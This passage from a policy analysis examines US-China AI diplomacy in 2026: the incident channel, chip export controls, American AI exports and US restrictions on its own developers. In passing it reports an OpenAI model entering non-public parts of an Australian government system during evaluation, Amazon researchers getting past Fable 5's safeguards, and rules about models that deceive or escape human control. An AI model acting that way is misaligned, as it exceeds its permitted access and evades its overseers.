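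Each government then published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
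| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The two texts are so similar that officials probably agreed most of the wording together. The dates differ only slightly, though "by November" would also have allowed a meeting in October. At least one side intended the difference in names. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's name for all AI. The Chinese list mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

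Each government kept its own term, a choice that anyone thinking in terms of discourse power would notice and that may also have practical consequences. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, so it is unclear whether an "SI incident" would be a rare emergency or a fault in any chatbot. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, had expected the two sides to try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Neither list defines a frontier model.

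### What happened in Shenzhen

Officials spent the next two months preparing for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, China. On 23 October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that the two governments were competing over the agenda while discussing whether to make AI cooperation one of the meeting's results.

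Bessent set out the American agenda in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Beijing was much vaguer. In September, Tsinghua University's CISS had published a complaint that China had not yet stated a clear public agenda, which left the United States to propose many of the topics and shape how the rest of the world saw the talks.

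Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to Xinhua's longer account in Chinese, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence", in that order. Xinhua used Trump's term when reporting his words, but the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting Xi's.

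On the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At this meeting, Xi warned about losing control of AI, while Trump worried about rules, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the containment reading.

It is less clear what the two leaders agreed about AI. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026), a news aggregator's summary, says they agreed to set up minimum guardrails. Neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel, although China had good reason to advertise a success at a summit it was hosting. I would not rely on the claim without an official text. The same summary says Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before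 the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

There is also no public record of the dialogue meeting as a separate body in November. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), said on 24 November only that the governments had scheduled a round for that month. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Officials could also have met privately. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit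 in Florida.

### What the incident channel lacks

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that some commentators have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, began as a teleprinter link. The two governments added the rules later, agreeing in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. In 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed centres for exchanging notifications.

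The AI channel has no public equivalent of these arrangements. EconoTimes found no statement of who would staff it, which incidents would require an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one.

OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If a model entered a Chinese government system in the same way, OpenAI might notice first and would have to tell Washington. American officials would then need to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to report to Beijing. If the threshold for reporting were too low, trivial alerts would bury the important ones, but if it were too high, Chinese security staff might discover the intrusion before anyone had warned them.

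Somebody in Beijing with enough authority would also have to take the call, and that has been a problem before. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

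Even a quick warning might not be believed, because a government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack would also want to blame an experimental model. The Chinese side would probably ask for records of what the model had done, and the Americans might refuse because the records could reveal how the model worked or how to defeat its safeguards. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

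Diplomats cannot settle all of this alone. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Talks* argues that both countries need agencies that can test models, define thresholds and follow up on what leaders approve. Without them, it concludes, the leaders will have produced "a channel rather than a process". Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. Abiri wants the next round to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an alert helps only after something has gone wrong.

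### What the talks reveal about Washington

A government that saw safety only as a weapon against China would have little reason to build this channel. American officials who used it would have to admit their own companies' failures to a rival, and their warning might save China from harm. The talks also count against the claim that Washington always wants to keep China out, since it chose China as its only partner in them.

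But so far the Americans have only promised to do this, which was easy. Keeping the promise would be harder the first time an alert was embarrassing. The talks also helped with other business. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads them, and during the September visit the leaders also extended a trade truce and backed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, said the visit had produced no major breakthroughs. The Chinese list of results places AI between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas. A president who cared nothing about AI risk might still have agreed to the talks to make the summit friendlier.

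A government can also want a hotline because it fears that a misunderstanding could start a war, even if it doesn't fear that AI will escape human control. The Americans and Soviets kept building missiles after they set up their hotline in 1963, and each still wanted to win. The incident channel is therefore fair evidence that American officials take some dangers from AI seriously, but it is little evidence of whether they also want to slow China down. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that he would put American leadership ahead of safety if the two conflicted, as Ding Di predicted of Washington in 2024.

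### The same question about Beijing

Asia Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. Bessent had said in May that an agreement was possible only because America was ahead. Each explanation favors the side that gave it, and either could be true even if no one feared AI.

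China's motives are also unclear. Xi called for human control of AI in September and November, which is consistent with real concern. The calls also made China look responsible beside an American president who was rejecting global rules, and they committed Xi to nothing that an inspector could check. In Geneva, Chinese officials had used a meeting about risk to complain about American restrictions. If Beijing still values the talks mainly for steadying the relationship, it could be content with regular meetings that decide very little.

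China's acceptance of the incident channel is somewhat better evidence. Chinese officials have often been wary of crisis hotlines with the United States, partly because they suspect that hotlines encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Sending an alert would also expose a failure by a Chinese laboratory, which the authorities would normally prefer to keep quiet.

However, China has cut off talks about shared dangers before. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and it halted nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Keeping the AI channel open through the next dispute over Taiwan would be much stronger evidence of Beijing's concern than anything Xi said in Shenzhen.

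## Chip controls and the export of American AI

When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions, the most important of which are on chips. Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a large model, and American companies design the best ones. Limits on selling them to China therefore affect Chinese AI more directly than any summit declaration. These limits are the best evidence that Washington wants to slow China's progress, but it is less clear that they have much to do with AI safety.

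### How the October 2022 controls work

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued two rules on China. Companies needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips. At first the requirement applied only to chips that exceeded two limits, one on how fast a chip calculated and the other on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The second limit mattered because developers split the training of a large model across many chips, which must constantly share results. Nvidia's A100 and H100, its best AI chips at the time, exceeded both limits.

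A ban on finished chips alone would have encouraged China to make its own, so BIS also restricted the machines and expertise needed to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the thresholds. A Chinese-owned factory faces a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS will normally refuse a licence, if it makes any of the following:

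- logic chips, which do the calculating, with modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below
- flash memory, which stores files, with 128 layers or more

BIS decides case by case whether to grant licences for exports to factories in China that belong to multinational companies. Americans also need a licence to help certain advanced factories in China. The rules cover some chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so a Taiwanese manufacturer cannot freely produce them for a Chinese customer.

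Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), a law firm's note to its clients, called the result of the new controls an "effective embargo". Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), from another American law firm, described the rules as the Biden administration's new approach to "technology containment". Chinese critics also use the word "containment".

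### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan had announced the new aim three weeks before the rules came out. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. As American chips improved, companies could sell China better ones. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". BIS officials used the same phrase when they briefed the public on the controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), so the speech is good evidence of the policy's purpose.

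Sullivan wanted to increase America's lead both by advancing faster and by holding its rivals back. He praised a new law that put $52 billion into American chipmaking, and he wanted to attract more foreign scientists. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He thought this proved that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" for harming adversaries.

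Sullivan said that Washington had created the US-EU Trade and Technology Council to help shape the "rules of the road" on emerging technology. He did not mention AI accidents or loss of control. A Chinese reader could thus find in the same speech a wish to write the rules and a wish to hold back competitors, neither of which Sullivan justified on grounds of AI safety. Lamb (2022), in an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, attributed American strategy that autumn to a "Cold War mentality".

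BIS gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. It said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. A government might do all of these deliberately with AI that works as intended. BIS did not mention the dangers of careless laboratories or of systems that escape human control.

The controls cover civilian buyers in China, such as shopping sites and hospitals, as well as the military. That breadth supports the view that the controls are meant to contain China, but BIS also had a practical reason for it. Civilian buyers can pass chips on to the army, and BIS complained that foreign governments sometimes prevented its inspectors from checking who was using American goods.

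### Tighter rules, then sales

| Date | American decision | China's access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | First broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| Oct 2023 | New limits that catch chips designed to avoid the first ones | Tighter |
| Dec 2024 | Controls on fast memory and more chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| Jan 2025 | "Diffusion rule" on chip sales worldwide | Tighter |
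| Apr 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| Dec 2025 and Jan 2026 | Sales of the more powerful H200 allowed, with conditions | Looser |
| Nov 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

Nvidia responded to the first controls by slowing the connections between its chips and selling the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on connection speed and based the rule on processing power instead, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 for Chinese customers.

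In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close partners could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced quotas, and China remained barred. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. The White House warned that powerful AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. In this case, Biden's officials did use a fear of catastrophe to justify chip controls, although the new quotas fell on countries such as India and Switzerland rather than China. The limits on weights also bound American developers, so helping them was not the government's only aim.

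Industry and allied governments protested the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The administration formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Donald Trump's policy on direct sales to China changed several times. His administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December Trump approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and wrote that 25 per cent would "be paid to the United States of America", ArcaMax reported. A rule published in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Its conditions include independent testing of the chips in the United States and a requirement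 that Chinese buyers screen their own customers (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026).

Congress was more hawkish on chip exports than the White House. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain chips, although David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed it.

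In November 2026 that committee released the licensing figures. BIS had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China in the six months to May, about a quarter of the number companies had asked to ship, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Of these, 272,000 were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. These actions make it hard to believe that the administration was determined to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military.

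Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was part of the reason. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that it was approving imports one case at a time and wanted companies to use Chinese chips. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing made them keep most of that allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

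Beijing's complaints about American controls can be sincere despite its own limits. China has lost its supply twice, so it has good reason not to depend on the same supplier again.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries, and on 15 November 2026 the administration moved to limit this. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies "significant" computing power (equivalent to roughly 760 H200s or more) to companies based in China. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sales to five more countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, would also need licences. BIS cited the risk that chips sold there would end up in China.

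Singapore was a founding member of both the network of AI safety institutes and Pax Silica, so belonging to America's AI groups does not guarantee easy access to American chips. Gao Longxu predicted in 2024 that members of the inner circle would face fewer checks than outsiders. In Singapore's case, Washington seems to have cared more about where the chips might be sent next than about the country's membership.

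The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the American side in the AI talks with Beijing, and the rule came out four days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. At Geneva, Chinese officials had already faced a negotiator, Tarun Chhabra, who also helped write controls.

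### Selling the American stack

The Trump administration also wants other countries to buy more American AI. On 23 July 2025, the day it published its AI Action Plan, Trump signed an executive order setting up an export programme for "full-stack" packages. Each package has to cover five things:

- chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
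- measures to protect the models and systems from attack
- applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

Groups of companies bid together and name the countries they want to sell to. The order offers them diplomatic backing and access to federal loans, loan guarantees, investment, feasibility studies and political risk insurance. They must still obey export controls.

The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export programme by July 2026, three times as many as it expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, called it "a race America has to win". In November the department chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) names some of the companies selected. Officials give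 the chosen groups priority when reviewing their exports, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The programme is now called American SI Exports, where "SI" stands for Trump's "super intelligence".

The consortia still have to find customers, and EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) points out that any federal help is conditional. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

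Agreements with Gulf governments have been more concrete. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised a company in the United Arab Emirates and another in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. A year later it agreed to allow exports worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). This permits the sales, but the chips may take years to arrive.

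Officials have been open about the purpose. Trump's order said that the world should adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," and went on to name chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google (quoted in Basu 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*).

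### How a purchase can carry rules

American developers build limits into their models, and buying American AI can tie a country to American rules in other ways too. Programmers usually write software for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's own tools, so moving to Huawei's chips may mean rewriting that software. If international experts later try to agree on a standard for testing AI services, a ministry that already uses an American model will probably prefer a standard that its system meets.

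American law also applies to chips after they are sold. Suppose a data centre in Jakarta rents its Nvidia chips to Indonesian companies and later decides to rent them to Chinese ones. If the new business exceeds the threshold, the November 2026 rule requires the data centre to get an American licence first, even though Indonesia never signed an agreement to exclude Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's lawyers explain that this applies even if the current owner took no part in the original purchase.

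China uses the same method. Basu argues that Huawei's position in many developing countries gives Beijing leverage over how they use the equipment and which standards govern it. The Atlantic Council's comparison of the American and Chinese plans describes Huawei's "AI in a Box", an all-in-one product for governments that often comes with financing and training in Chinese approaches to regulation. Thibaut, a contributor to the comparison, thought the American programme was copying this approach without the patient diplomacy that had made it work.

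China is a counterexample to the argument that technology brings rules with it. Chinese companies trained their models on Nvidia chips for years, and Chinese regulators still made those models uphold core socialist values. American hardware gave Washington the power to cut off supplies but little say over Chinese law. Chips probably bring fewer rules with them than models do, because the choice of which questions to answer is built into the model.

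Customers can also mix layers from different suppliers. A company in Nairobi can download a Chinese model for free and run it on American chips in a European firm's data centre. Kazakhstan joined China's AI organisation despite relying on American chips. Basu finds that developing countries use Chinese AI selectively without endorsing China's political programme, and they can treat American products the same way.

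Buyers may also be wary of depending on the United States. Iria Puyosa, another contributor to the Atlantic Council's comparison, expected many developing countries to hesitate before relying more on a power that seemed indifferent to their needs. In November 2026 the administration chose its export consortia in the same week that it imposed new licence requirements on Indonesia and Brazil. Either country could reasonably worry that Washington might add other conditions once a data centre was running.

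### Whether fear of AI shaped the controls

Some of the people behind the 2022 controls did worry about advanced AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, cites *WIRED* reporting that traced key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, as well as Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET and RAND, a research organisation that influenced the administration. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

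According to Transformer, after ChatGPT's release Biden's officials grew more concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Some came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whichever country built it first. People who believe this may sincerely fear powerful AI, but the disaster they fear is China building it first. They therefore have a reason to want to slow China down even if every laboratory is perfectly careful.

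The military explanation accounts for more of the evidence. BIS gave military reasons for the controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The first Trump administration had already restricted chip supplies to Huawei and worked to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The 2022 controls also covered flash memory, much of which goes into phones and ordinary storage. A wish to limit China's military and its chip industry explains that much better than fear of AGI does.

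Members of Congress still make the military argument. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* that chips drove events on the battlefield and could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) credited controls with strengthening America's position in an "AI Arms Race". Politicians like these would probably have supported some controls even if nobody in Washington had studied existential risk. Matheny and others may have had more influence on the design of the controls, particularly their focus on the computing power needed to train large models.

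Under the controls, access to chips also does not depend on a laboratory's safety practices, though one would expect it to if their main purpose were to prevent AI accidents. A Chinese laboratory with excellent safeguards gets no more chips than a reckless one, and a reckless American laboratory can buy as many as it can afford. A government mainly worried about accidents could have offered licences to Chinese companies that accepted safety tests, but the tests in the 2026 rule are of the chips.

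### Two administrations compared

Biden's officials talked about catastrophic risk and restricted chips. Trump's officials mostly dropped the subject, promoted exports and allowed some sales to China, but then restricted rented chips as well. Since controls continued after officials mostly stopped talking about catastrophic risk, Washington evidently does not need AI safety as a pretext for them. Officials of both parties openly cite military competition, which is a sufficient reason.

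The Trump administration, which loosened the controls, also doubts that AGI is near. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". As Transformer points out, the case for cutting off China's chips is weaker if no decisive breakthrough is near, and the administration can aim for market share instead. This suggests that fear of powerful AI was probably one of the causes of containment for some of Biden's officials, rather than a cover for it. If so, Chinese critics were right that these officials wanted to slow China but wrong to infer that their fear was insincere.

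Two administrations are too few to settle this, because they differed in many other ways. Nvidia lobbied hard for sales, and Trump wanted trade deals and the 25 per cent payment. Allowing sales can also be a way to hold China back. Sacks argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China more reason to develop its own. Beijing's limits on chip imports suggest that it took this possibility seriously.

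Trump's officials did not give up safety language completely. In the spring of 2026 Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Few statements by an American official support the containment reading so directly. He defined safety as American control of the rules and named no hazard that a foreign standard would fail to prevent.

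## Limits Western governments place on their own AI companies

Chip controls restrain Chinese companies, but Washington has also restrained its own several times. It would have little reason to do so if it used AI safety only as a tool against China. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) describes the Trump administration's treatment of advanced models as a "de facto" licensing system. On 3 December, officials and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, set dates for hiring outside auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

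Such limits could be costly signals, but some of them cost the companies very little, and one lasted less than three weeks.

| Measure | Hazard named | What companies must do | Cost to them | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, Oct 2023 to Jan 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Report large training runs and safety test results | Paperwork, disclosure of secrets | Yes, until repeal |
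| California's frontier AI law, from Jan 2026 | Mass casualties or $1 billion of damage | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Compliance work, possible fines | Yes |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Offer the government up to 30 days' early access | Possible delay | No |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Cyberattacks | Obtain a licence before giving foreigners access | Lost business, stricter filters | Yes |
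| White House accord, Sept 2026 | Models entering computer systems unexpectedly | Hire auditors, set internal controls, hold board reviews | Fees and staff time | No |

### Reporting rules in Washington and California

Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no known model had reached at the time. Companies had to describe how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or could use deception to evade human control. The duty was binding because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. But officials gained no power to stop a release, and the department expected the rule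 to cover no more than 15 companies.

Biden also wanted cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. That rule would have had little purpose without foreign rivals, but the requirement to report on American models would have made sense even if China had no AI industry. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls both rules small compared with what Trump has done since.

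Trump had campaigned against the order as a hindrance to innovation. He repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. The repeal, like the later change in official speeches, is poor evidence of whether Biden's officials were sincere.

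California's law is harder to explain as containment, because a state government does not run foreign policy and California depends heavily on its technology companies for tax revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It covers the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A model could do this, for example, by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish their plans for preventing such incidents and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

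In December 2025, the Trump administration was still trying to override state AI laws. The president's June 2026 order no longer mentioned doing so, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It can fine violators up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Most of these developers are American, so the EU's rules are limited evidence of whether governments will restrain their own companies.

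### The June order on early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Trump administration, which had spent its first year removing limits on AI companies, began to draft an order on testing such models. Trump postponed the signing after the White House had invited technology executives to it, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under the draft, the government would have asked to see models for up to 90 days before release. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) cites reports that Trump thought the draft would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models.

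Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* asks the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, to decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence.

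Officials could want that month of early access even if they did not expect a catastrophe, because an intelligence agency would like to see a powerful new tool before everyone else. A model that finds flaws in American software can also find them in foreign software, and the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies would be able to study offensive as well as defensive uses. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

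The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The answer would help show what officials want. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models before its release, and a government worried mainly about dangerous models would presumably want that help to continue.

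### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected cybersecurity partners could use it. Amazon researchers then got past some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The government learned of their report.

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and a second model. The company did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now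 needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to the models, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, claimed that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described the flaws as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them too. The law firm Spencer Fane reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives had signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, though Amazon, a major investor in the company, had little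 reason to exaggerate it.

The department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable was back on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's concessions. It had added a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with tests, and computing power. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would dislike the government being able to switch off its products at will.

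### Why the withdrawal is ambiguous

US officials seem to have wanted to keep a powerful technology out of foreign hands. As written, the letter was a poor defence against a hacking tool, because it did not stop Americans from using Fable, and an American criminal could misuse it as easily as a foreign one. American organisations also got Mythos back first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 1 July that his department had worked with the company to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to the Miami Herald.

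However, officials may have used export controls because they were quick. Congress has given the president no explicit power to recall an AI model, but the Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it had done to block some chip sales to China. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans, which makes sense if they were worried about the model itself. The Harvard Law Review explains that the law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

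The ban would also have been an odd way to hold back China, because Anthropic already refused to serve customers there. Most of the foreign users who lost access were in friendly countries. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the administration was not enforcing Biden's existing controls on exporting models. Those controls would have kept American models in general from China, whereas the ban applied to a single American company. Some Chinese commentators compared the ban to Cold War tactics, but Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported its end without complaining about containment.

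Officials may have had a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking capabilities.

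Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, which a grudge does not explain. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wide release. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, which would make even a polite request hard to refuse. It also warns that a president with this much discretion could hold back one company's model and let a competitor, perhaps one in which he or his family had invested, release its own. A government can therefore restrain its own companies to gain power over them, even if it neither fears AI nor wants to contain China.

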